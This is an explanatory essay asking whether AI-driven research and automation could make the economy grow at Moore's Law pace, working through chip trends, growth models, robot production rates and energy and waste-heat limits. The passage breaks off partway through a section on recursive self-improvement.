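# Could AI-driven research and recursive self-improvement make the economy grow as fast as Moore's Law?

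## What does growing as fast as Moore's Law mean?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches that chips use to compute, and their number followed this pattern so closely for so long that "Moore's Law" has become shorthand for rapid technical progress. Economic output in rich countries grows much more slowly, by 2 to 3% a year, so it doubles every 23 to 35 years.

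Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) might close the gap. Long-run growth comes mostly from better technology, which comes from research, and AI has begun to do research, including research on AI itself. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, technology might advance faster than it ever has with human researchers. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that steady exponential growth is a recent historical anomaly, and that the world economy plainly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. This shows that growth rates can change, but it isn't evidence that growth will accelerate again, let alone by the factor of fourteen needed here.

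### Transistors, and what a dollar buys

Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the original version in 1965. He found from five years of data that the number of components on a chip had doubled roughly every year, and he projected 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to about two years, according to *Moore's Law*, a page by the engineering body IEEE. The revised version held up well. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling time of 2.03 years, according to Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*.

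The recent record is less clear, because the growth rate depends on whether transistors are counted per package or per piece of silicon. NVIDIA is the largest supplier of AI chips. Its A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. NVIDIA gives 208 billion for Blackwell, which followed in 2024, and 336 billion for Rubin, the 2026 generation. From the A100 to Rubin, the count per package doubled every 2.3 years on average, slightly slower than Moore's Law. But Blackwell and Rubin each join two large pieces of silicon in one package, while the older chips had one. The count per piece doubled about every 3.7 years.

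The manufacturers' own figures also show that Moore's Law has slowed down on the strict definition. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at TSMC, which makes these chips, puts the gain in transistor density at around 20% per manufacturing generation in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*. At that rate, density takes almost four generations to double. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, suggested in 2023 that transistor counts were doubling every three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore’s Law*.

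Chip buyers want computation, though, so the measure that matters to them is performance per dollar. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It can grow faster than transistor density because designers also improve the circuits. For example, NVIDIA says the matrix arithmetic units in Rubin do twice as much per clock cycle as those in Blackwell.

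The 49% estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted money spent on them, then fitted a trend to just twelve quarters. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Growth was also uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The performance figures are theoretical peaks from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. A comparison over nine years gives a similar rate. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, doubling roughly every 1.7 years. It is still growing at the old pace, though transistors no longer shrink fast enough to deliver that growth alone.

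### The yardstick

A doubling every two years means multiplying by the square root of two, 1.414, each year. That is a compounded rate of 41%. Growth equations use a continuous rate instead, the rate at a single instant, and here it is 34.7%. The two numbers describe one and the same speed. Growth during the year builds on growth earlier in the year, so 34.7% applied continuously leaves the total 41% higher after twelve months. The conversion is short:

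continuous rate = 0.693 ÷ doubling time

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It is easy to trip over this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe Moore's Law as growth of around 35% a year, and they mean the same doubling every two years that others call 41%.

| What grows | Doubling time | Compounded rate | Continuous rate | Multiple after ten years |
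|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich economy at 2.5% | 28 years | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.28 |
| Moore's Law pace | 2 years | 41% | 34.7% | 32 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 49% | 40% | 54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 150% | 92% | about 9,500 |

The ten-year column assumes that each rate lasts, which is hard to imagine for the bottom row. That row also reflects higher spending as well as technical progress. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with more than half of this growth coming from customers spending more and the rest from better chips.

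Over a decade, an economy growing at 2.5% a year becomes 1.28 times as large, while one growing at the pace of Moore's Law becomes 32 times as large. In a country with a constant population and an average income of $50,000, the average would rise to $64,000 in the first case and $1.6 million in the second, in today's prices.

### Hardware, AI capability and output

Much confusion in this debate comes from conflating three quantities. Computing performance per dollar already grows at the pace of Moore's Law. Economic output, the value of all goods and services after inflation, grows far more slowly. Growth in AI capability is the hardest to measure because it has no natural unit.

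The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Progress is clearly faster, but a gain in points is not a percentage growth rate, and whether capability "doubled" depends entirely on the scale one picks.

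Algorithmic efficiency, a related quantity, does have a unit. It is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the computation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to train a model to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, far faster than Moore's Law, while growth in rich economies stayed in single digits.

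So fast progress in AI need not show up in output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, which helps to produce everything else. Research on AI could accelerate on narrow capability alone while broad capability lags, for instance because the data needed to learn other kinds of work are scarce. They admit that the clean split is a simplification, since skill at coding or mathematics is useful well beyond AI laboratories. For the economy to grow as fast as Moore's Law, total output would have to double every two years, and a high benchmark score or rapid revenue growth at an AI company would not be enough to show that.

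### A small economy to reason with

Economists reason about growth with a *production function*, an equation that turns inputs into output. Imagine an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines that makes 100 units of goods a year:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (the machines) and L is labour. The exponents are the *capital share* and the *labour share*. Under competition, owners of machines receive a third of income and workers two thirds, which is close to the split in real economies. Output doubles if machines and labour both double, but it rises only to 126 if machines alone double, because each worker then has more equipment than they can use well.

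A is *total factor productivity* (TFP), output per unit of combined labour and capital. It stands for technology in a broad sense, and a 1% rise in A yields 1% more output from the same people and machines. In practice it yields more than that after a while, since a richer economy also builds more machines. If people save a constant fraction of income and the workforce stays fixed, capital ends up growing as fast as output, and the arithmetic becomes

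growth of output = growth of TFP + 1/3 × growth of output

so output grows one and a half times as fast as TFP. For growth of 2.5% a year, TFP has to rise by about 1.65%. For Moore's Law pace it has to rise by 23% (both as continuous rates). That is a useful number to hold on to: in an economy that still needs people as much as today's does, all of technology would have to improve by 23% a year, in haircuts and house-building as well as in chips.

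An economy that needs people less would behave differently, and the *elasticity of substitution* measures how much less. It captures how easily one input replaces another. The equation above has an elasticity of exactly one. Keep the 100 workers, multiply the machines by ten, and vary only the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 machines | Output with unlimited machines | Workers' share of income with 1,000 machines |
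|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 143 | 150 | 95% |
| 1 | 215 | unlimited | 67% |
| 2 | 296 | unlimited | 39% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 400 | unlimited | 17% |

In the top row, labour is a *bottleneck*. Output cannot rise above 150 however many machines are added, and workers collect nearly all the income because they are the scarce input. When the elasticity is above one, machines can sustain growth by themselves and the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity in today's economy at one or below. For them, the central question about AI is whether it will raise the elasticity above one.

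On a *balanced growth* path, output and technology grow at constant rates, as they roughly have in rich countries for well over a century. Under *explosive growth*, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Suppose an economy starts out growing at 1.8% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The first doubling takes 28 years, the next 14, then 7, then 3.5. All the doublings together take 56 years, at which point output would be infinite. No real economy can get there, so some limit that this example leaves out must slow growth first.

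In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the difference between the two paths in terms of feedback loops. Today's economy has one main loop, in which savings from output pay for machines that produce more output. This loop weakens as machines accumulate while the number of workers stays fixed. AI that does workers' tasks adds more loops. Growth becomes explosive once a dollar spent on running AI ultimately generates more than a dollar of output.

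Explosive growth is different from growth at Moore's Law pace. The economy in the example is explosive from its first day, yet it takes 53 of its 56 years to reach a continuous growth rate of 34.7%. An economy that doubled every two years forever would keep Moore's Law pace on a balanced growth path. So a proof that growth explodes in some model doesn't establish whether anyone alive today would see Moore's Law pace, and a proof that it doesn't explode doesn't rule out growth settling at a very high rate.

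### More machines or better ideas

Trammell and Korinek group the ways AI could raise growth into two categories. The first is automating production, so that machines make more machines. If robots could do all the work in a robot factory, and in the mines and power stations that supply it, their number could grow without being limited by the supply of human workers. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this possibility in 2001. Output can grow this way even if technology doesn't improve. For it to grow as fast as Moore's Law, the stock of machines must double every two years, after replacing those that wear out.

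The other is automating research, so that machines produce better ideas. This includes *recursive self-improvement*. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some people now apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most tools in human history, while others reserve it for AI that has fully automated the process. The most workable definition is between these two, and covers any AI that contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, whether or not people still take part.

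Recursive self-improvement in that sense has already begun, but it does not guarantee *self-sustaining acceleration*, a harder condition in which progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Good assumed the first would lead to the second. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automated AI research need not keep accelerating if each advance makes the next one hard enough to find.

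Automating production and automating research can reinforce each other. With fixed technology, self-replicating machines grow in number at a steady exponential rate. If research also improves them, the growth rate itself rises. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double in number one year and triple the next. They find that automating production alone raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone may or may not do so, which means self-improving software might not transform the economy by itself.

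The reason lies in the *idea production function*, the equation for how research turns into technical progress. In its simplest form, which Bloom and colleagues take as their starting point, the growth rate of TFP equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If research productivity were constant, growing at the pace of Moore's Law, which is fourteen times today's growth rate, would take fourteen times as many researchers. AI systems that could do the job might supply that many quickly. But Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked, including in the semiconductor industry, which kept Moore's Law going only by hiring ever more researchers.

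## Could growth reach that pace if machines only replaced workers?

If ideas keep getting harder to find, the most reliable route to fast growth may be one that needs few new ideas, in which machines take over people's work while research continues at its present speed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* bases the case for this on constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much. People could invest their savings to double a workforce of robots, which they can't do with human workers.

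### Hanson's model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a production function much like the one for the economy of 100 workers, with a separate term for computers:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

M is ordinary computers, and K now covers all other capital, including education and training. The exponents add up to 0.77 rather than one, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%, as if the missing 0.23 belonged to something nobody can make more of, such as land. Hanson chose this to keep the estimates conservative and to rule out explosive growth from the start.

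Technology improves at fixed rates that nothing in the model can change. General technology grows by 1% a year and the population by 1.5%. The price of computers halves every two years, a continuously compounded decline of 34.7% a year.

The growth rate of output depends on how fast each input grows. Investors add ordinary capital until its return drops to the interest rate. Since Hanson assumes a constant interest rate under steady growth, capital grows exactly as fast as output. Investors treat computers the same way, but a dollar buys more computers every year, so their number grows 34.7 points faster than output. While people do all the labour,

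growth = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × growth + 0.02 × (growth + 34.7%)

and the solution is 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years. Hanson calls this a familiar rate for the world economy.

Now suppose computers become cheap enough to do any job that a person can do. Firms buy machine workers until the last one earns no more than any other computer, so labour also grows 34.7 points faster than output. Human population growth drops out of the equation:

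growth = 1% + 0.5 × growth + 0.27 × (growth + 34.7%)

The solution is 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months, which is faster than Moore's Law.

Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stay constant in the second equation, growth is 4.3%, the same as before the machines arrived. So replacing workers isn't enough by itself in this model. The economy grows at the pace of Moore's Law because its workers are computers, which get cheaper at that pace.

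The cost of the machines' bodies therefore matters, because Hanson prices a machine worker as if it were all computer. If half of labour's share went to motors, steel and other parts that don't get cheaper, the same equation would give growth of 26% a year, a doubling every 2.6 years.

The result also depends heavily on the exponents. When Hanson raises them all by a fifth, and lowers general technology growth to keep the starting growth rate the same, the doubling time falls below six months. Raising the exponents shrinks the missing share from 0.23 to under 0.08, so there is much less to hold growth back.

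Work that only people can do slows growth. Hanson's example is the status of being served by a real human. If such work keeps a 5% share of output, the economy doubles every 27 months, a continuous growth rate of 31%, which is slightly too slow for Moore's Law. By the same equation, the economy can match Moore's Law only if the human-only share is at most 3.5%. Labour starts with 25% of output, so machines would have to take over about six sevenths of all work by value.

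In the basic version of Hanson's model, computers become able to do every job at once. He also built a version in which they take over one type of job after another, starting where people have the smallest advantage. Growth rates before and after the changeover are much the same as in the basic version, and the changeover can be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over machines, and that advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

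Fast growth of this kind need not raise wages. The number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year, much faster than output, so output per worker falls. Wages fall with it, about as fast as computer prices. People could still become much richer by owning capital.

Hanson's most dramatic variant assumes that technology improves through experience, or *learning by doing*. Each 1% increase in production experience improves general technology by 0.23%, and each 1% increase in experience with computers cuts their price by 0.89%. Hanson chose these values so that an economy without machine workers still doubles every 16 years. If machines then take over labour worth 0.9% of output, the doubling time falls to 13 months. At 1%, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without limit. If technology instead improves at fixed rates, the same 0.9% shift only shortens the doubling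 time from 16 years to 14.

A model in which automating 4% of labour turns ordinary growth into explosive growth is too sensitive to use as a forecast, and Hanson prefers the conservative version. Still, it suggests that growth could exceed 45% if faster growth also speeds up technology.

### When only land is scarce

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion without relying on computer prices. In their simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for workers and soon outnumber people so heavily that output is just the number of machines times what each can make. If each machine can build one machine a year and the economy saves half its output, the stock of machines grows by 50% a year before wear and tear.

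This can start even if robots don't keep getting cheaper. Once robots can do all work, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, whatever they cost. In Trammell and Korinek's model, with a capital share of one third, that happens when equipment per worker is worth more than half the cost of a robot that could replace the worker. An economy with $200,000 of equipment per worker would therefore start building such robots at any cost below $400,000 each. That threshold is high enough that the main uncertainty is whether machines can do the work at all.

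The usual objection is that land and natural resources would run short. Trammell and Korinek take it seriously and add a fixed factor, which they call land for brevity. If land earns a constant share of income, then on a balanced growth path

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ land's share of income

If machines replaced workers, every input except land would grow along with output. With land earning 5% of income, the growth of the other inputs would account for 95% of economic growth, and only 5% would have to come from better technology. Output would then grow twenty times as fast as technology. Today it grows only one and a half times as fast, because people are scarce as well as land, and the two together earn about two thirds of income.

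| Share of income earned by inputs nobody can make more of | Output growth when technology grows 1.73% a year |
|---|---|
| 67% (labour and land today) | 2.6% |
| 23% (Hanson's missing share) | 7.5% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 34.7% |
| 2.5% | 69% |

Technology growth of about 1.7% a year, roughly what a rich economy needs for 2.5% growth today, would be enough for the economy to grow at the pace of Moore's Law. But this calculation divides by land's small share of income, so an error of a few percentage points in that share would change the result greatly. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that the share isn't noticeably rising. That is encouraging, but it describes an economy that grows by a few percent a year. The calculation also assumes that land's share stays constant, which holds if the elasticity of substitution between land and everything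 else is exactly one. If the elasticity is lower, land's share rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and output eventually stalls.

### How much capital would it take?

The formula for land gives a growth rate in the very long run. Whether an economy could get there depends on how quickly it can build its machines, and one line of accounting settles that:

growth of capital = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

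Suppose the economy saves half of its output and 7% of its capital wears out each year. To grow by 35% a year, it needs annual output worth 84% of its capital, so its capital can be worth only about 1.2 years of output. Rich economies today hold capital worth three to four years of output, including housing.

| Capital, in years of output | Growth if half of output is saved | Growth if everything is saved |
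|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5% | 18% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 35% | 76% |

With today's ratio of capital to output, growth would fall short of Moore's Law even if people consumed nothing. Hanson's equations imply a high saving rate, though they don't include one explicitly. If investors discount the future by 2% a year and have logarithmic preferences, a standard case that Hanson mentions, an economy growing at 45% a year has to invest about three quarters of its output, even if nothing wears out, as Hanson assumes. Rich countries invest about a fifth.

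The accounting also shows that the land formula might take effect slowly. If capital starts at three years of output, with a saving rate of one half, 7% depreciation, a land share of 5% and technology growing by 1.73% a year, output grows by about 11% in the first year. Growth takes 45 years to reach 20%, and well over a century to reach 30%. At Moore's Law pace, each unit of capital must produce two and a half times as much as it does at the start, which takes a long time when technology improves by less than 2% a year. So ordinary technical progress could sustain growth at Moore's Law pace but would not bring the economy to that pace within a lifetime. Reaching it that soon would require an automated economy that needs much less capital per unit of output from early on.

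The same arithmetic helps with a different objection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth rest on a "knife-edge" assumption that doubling the capital stock exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

This is correct, but a lot depends on how long "eventually" is. Suppose technical progress stops in an economy that already grows at Moore's Law pace, with the saving and depreciation rates above. If everything except land is reproducible and land earns 5% of income, growth ends only after capital has multiplied by about three million billion. If inputs that can't be reproduced earn a third of income, growth ends after a 210-fold increase in capital, and if they earn two thirds, as labour and land do now, it ends after a 15-fold increase. Diminishing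 returns would therefore hardly matter unless the economy still needed people, in which case they would limit growth quickly.

### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Much of today's capital is houses, shops and offices, which a robot workforce wouldn't need. So the pace of growth would depend on how quickly the equipment that makes equipment could produce more of itself.

The simplest estimates are of how soon a robot could pay for itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write for the research institute Forethought, consider a robot that replaces a manual job with a salary of $50,000. They assume it brings its employer at least five times that, $250,000 a year, which would pay for a second robot in six months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates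 that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

These figures are a better measure of how profitable the first robots would be than of how fast an economy could grow. They use today's wages, which robots would push down as they multiplied. They also cover only the robot itself, but a second robot needs a second workplace with its own machines, power supply and raw materials, and these take longer to pay for themselves.

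Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes those other things by using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder combined the tables for 398 sectors of the American economy in 2017 with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. Binder then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together if robots did all the work, the economy reinvested everything, and production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

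Binder's calculation adds one cost after another. Each row below includes the costs in the rows above it, and all the rates are continuous:

| What the calculation includes | Equipment used as today | Plants staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 85% | 138% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Mining and fossil fuels twice as costly | 51% | 70% | 120% |
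| Delivery and construction times | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| Household consumption | 23% | 32% | 57% |

The growth rates in the bottom row fall both below and above the Moore's Law pace of 34.7%. If equipment is used as intensively as today, the economy doubles every three years. If plants are staffed day and night, it doubles every 2.2 years, slightly slower than Moore's Law. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between day-and-night staffing and continuous running, since machines would still need cooling and repairs.

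Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres another 0.5%. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth in the second row at day-and-night staffing would still be fast, at 46% instead of 79%. Most of the work is in heavy industry, with construction rising from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17%.

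Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder sets it with a standard model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later, and admits that nobody knows how people would save in such an economy. Rivalry between countries could push saving far higher. If two equal countries could each grow by 80% a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other produces more than twice as much after two years.

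Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. In a one-sector example from a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with all output reinvested and nothing wearing out,

growth = (output ÷ capital) × e^(−growth × construction time)

If a factory takes two years to build, an economy growing at Moore's Law pace doubles in size before the factory opens. The economy therefore needs twice as much output per unit of capital as it would if factories appeared instantly. In Binder's full model, a two-year delay for buildings cuts the maximum growth rate from 79% to 49%.

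Better choices among known production methods could raise all these numbers. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, which makes sense when labour is expensive too. Using input-output tables going back to 1947, Binder finds that the maximum growth rate of a fully automated American economy has more than halved since then, because production now requires more capital per unit of output. If robot labour were nearly free, the older, less capital-intensive methods could become cheaper again. Removing offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments would save more capital, and so would building cheaper machines that don't last as long. With all these changes, Binder estimates a maximum growth rate of 100 to 200% a year before accounting for consumption, which means doubling every four to eight months. These adjustments are much more speculative than the basic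 calculation, particularly the one for short-lived machines, which depends on engineering limits that nobody has studied in detail.

There are two reasons to be careful about treating this calculation as economic growth. Binder measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it to GDP, because prices would change drastically once machines made everything. The calculation also covers an economy that mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings. Whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't matter in that economy, but it matters a great deal for total output, as Hanson's 3.5% limit on human-only work suggests.

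### From today's factories to self-copying ones

Even if an automated economy could double every two years, today's economy isn't set up to grow that fast. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest possible transition, assuming that it starts when AI can do all work and that consumption never falls below its present level. Binder uses energy production to measure the economy's size, because everything needs energy and no other essential sector expands as slowly. If the economy saves half its output and the average construction delay is six months, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If the economy saves only 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Converting existing buildings and equipment would speed this up by a few months at most, since people still need most of them and houses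 are poorly suited to use as factories.

In the central case, growth would average about 16% a year during the first doubling and 30% during the second. That is far above historical rates but slower than Moore's Law, and both figures are for an economy that is completely automated from the first day.

Current robot production suggests an even slower start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing. Output of robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, was about 570,000 and took eight years to double.

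Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see what a sudden surge in demand could achieve. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with massive government funding. Car factories are the closest match to robot factories, and the quickest take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

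Parts could also run short. Every large joint of a humanoid robot needs a precision gearbox called a reducer, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's entire output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 robots a year. That is far fewer than the 100 million to a billion a year that 80,000 Hours suggests could be made by converting the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year.

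Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder estimates that a robot working around the clock replaces about four people. Ten million robots a year would then replace 40 million workers a year, about 1% of the world's workforce. These estimates leave out robots that help build robots, which would make growth fast later on, so they are a better guide to the first few years than to the tenth.

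In principle, machines might one day copy themselves much faster than any factory does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies reproduce within weeks and argue that industry could expand at a similar speed if robots ever matched them. This shows that physics allows very short doubling times. But a fruit fly grows from sugar and yeast at room temperature, and nobody knows how to build a steelworks or a chip factory that way. Doing so would take the kind of new technology that growth from replacing workers was supposed not to need.

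### Ore, energy and heat

An economy that doubles every two years would be about 1,000 times as large after two decades. It would reach some physical limits before others.

Oil would run short first. Binder calculates that the economy would quadruple in four years, and that building the capital for this would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The alternative is to electrify everything, which takes more capital. With plants staffed day and night and all output reinvested, Binder's maximum annual growth rate falls from 79% with fossil fuels to 50% with nuclear power and 45% with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at costs projected for 2030. If only half of output were reinvested, the solar economy would double about every three years, even without construction delays. The 45% figure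 is probably too high, because Binder agrees with a commenter that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply.

Metals look easier to supply. According to the appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, iron and aluminium are plentiful at every scale considered, while copper is among the metals most affected. The ore that miners dig has fallen from 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. An economy ten times the present size would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper, close to the point where copper stops forming separate mineral grains and extraction becomes vastly more expensive. Copper mining would then need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier. Higher metal prices would therefore slow growth only slightly.

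Energy sets a firmer limit. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as the world uses, which they cite to show how much room is left. That is plenty at ordinary growth rates, but it amounts to little more than twelve doublings. If energy use grows in step with output, an economy growing at Moore's Law pace would, after 25 years, use as much energy as all that sunlight supplies. By then, an average income of $50,000 would have grown to about $250 million.

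Well before that, the Earth would become too hot. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) estimates that using 12,000 trillion watts would warm the Earth by 7 °C, and using 22,000 trillion would warm it by 12 °C. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of 19 trillion watts.

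| Limit | Multiple of today's scale | Years at Moore's Law pace |
|---|---|---|
| Oil reserves largely exhausted | 4 | 4 |
| Copper ore down to about 0.15% | 10 | 7 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 7 °C | 630 | 19 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 12 °C | 1,200 | 20 |
| Energy use equals sunlight at the surface | 5,000 | 25 |

Tolerating more heat would let growth continue only a little longer. A planet radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses this relationship to define an outer limit at which the surface reaches the boiling point of water. At Moore's Law pace, the planet would reach that limit only about seven years after it had warmed by 12 °C.

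Solar power might avoid part of the problem, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that an Earth-like planet loses habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1% a year, whether the energy comes from its star or from the planet itself. At Moore's Law pace, energy use would grow by the same factor in 29 years.

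These dates all assume that the energy needed per unit of output stays constant, but it falls slightly each year. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025 while the world economy grew robustly. If energy per unit of output fell by 2% a year, the economy would reach the sunlight limit in 26 years instead of 25. To put the limit off for a century, it would have to fall by 26% a year, which is hard to imagine in an economy of foundries and building sites. Such a delay might be possible if growth shifted towards things that need very little energy, or if industry moved into space.

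These limits don't prevent an economy from reaching the pace of Moore's Law. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power 100 trillion robots, if they used energy about as efficiently as the human body. But the limits restrict how long the pace could last, and they rule out reaching it slowly. The economy with a 5% land share starts at 11% growth and speeds up only as fast as ordinary technology allows. After about 53 years, it would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, and its growth would still be only 21%.

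## When does AI that improves AI accelerate, hold steady or slow down?

With ordinary technical progress, even an automated economy would take too long to reach Moore's Law pace, so technology would have to improve faster. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the classic argument that AI could bring this about. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" because designing machines is one of those activities, so each machine could design a better one.

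But an endless series of improvements can still add up to a limited gain. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 150. If improvements then get harder to find, and each gain is half the last, the next machines score 175, 187.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none reaches 200. An explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes, which Good's premises don't specify.

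### One equation, three outcomes

Let S be the level of some technology that helps to improve itself. A simple equation for its progress is

improvement in S per year = c × S^(1 − β)

where c is a constant and β (beta) captures how returns change as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = c × S^(−β)

If β is positive, the growth rate falls as S rises, so each doubling of S takes longer than the last, though progress never stops. If β is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on S, and growth is exponential at the constant rate c. If β is negative, every advance raises the growth rate, and growth is explosive.

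The easiest way to work out the timing is to follow the inverse of the growth rate, which is S^β ÷ c. Its own percentage growth is β times that of S, so in absolute terms it changes by β × growth rate × (1 ÷ growth rate). The growth rate cancels, which leaves

1 ÷ growth rate = 1 ÷ starting growth rate + β × years elapsed

If β = −0.5 and the technology's growth starts at 3% a year, the inverse of the growth rate starts at 33.3 years and falls by half a year every year. The technology reaches Moore's Law pace, an inverse of 2.9 years, after about 61 years. The inverse reaches zero after about 67 years, when growth becomes infinite.

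| Years elapsed | Growth with β = 0.5 | Growth with β = 0 | Growth with β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 30 | 2.1% | 3% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 3% | 12% |
| 61 | 1.6% | 3% | 35% |
| 65 | 1.5% | 3% | 120% |
| 67 | 1.5% | 3% | infinite |

In the explosive case, growth takes six decades to reach Moore's Law pace, and by then the technology is about 130 times as good as at the start. Growth keeps accelerating through that pace, rising from 30% to 40% in just 20 months.

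Self-improvement alone produces a constant growth rate only if β is exactly zero. If β is very close to zero, the rate could stay roughly constant for a while. For growth that starts at Moore's Law pace to stay between 30% and 40% a year for twenty years, β must be within about 0.02 of zero. Neither I. J. Good's argument nor the equation gives any reason to expect β to be that close.

### What human researchers add

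So far the equation has no people in it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was responding to models in which a larger research effort permanently raised the growth rate, a prediction that didn't match the record of industrialised countries. In the form that later work on AI uses, Jones's idea production function is

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

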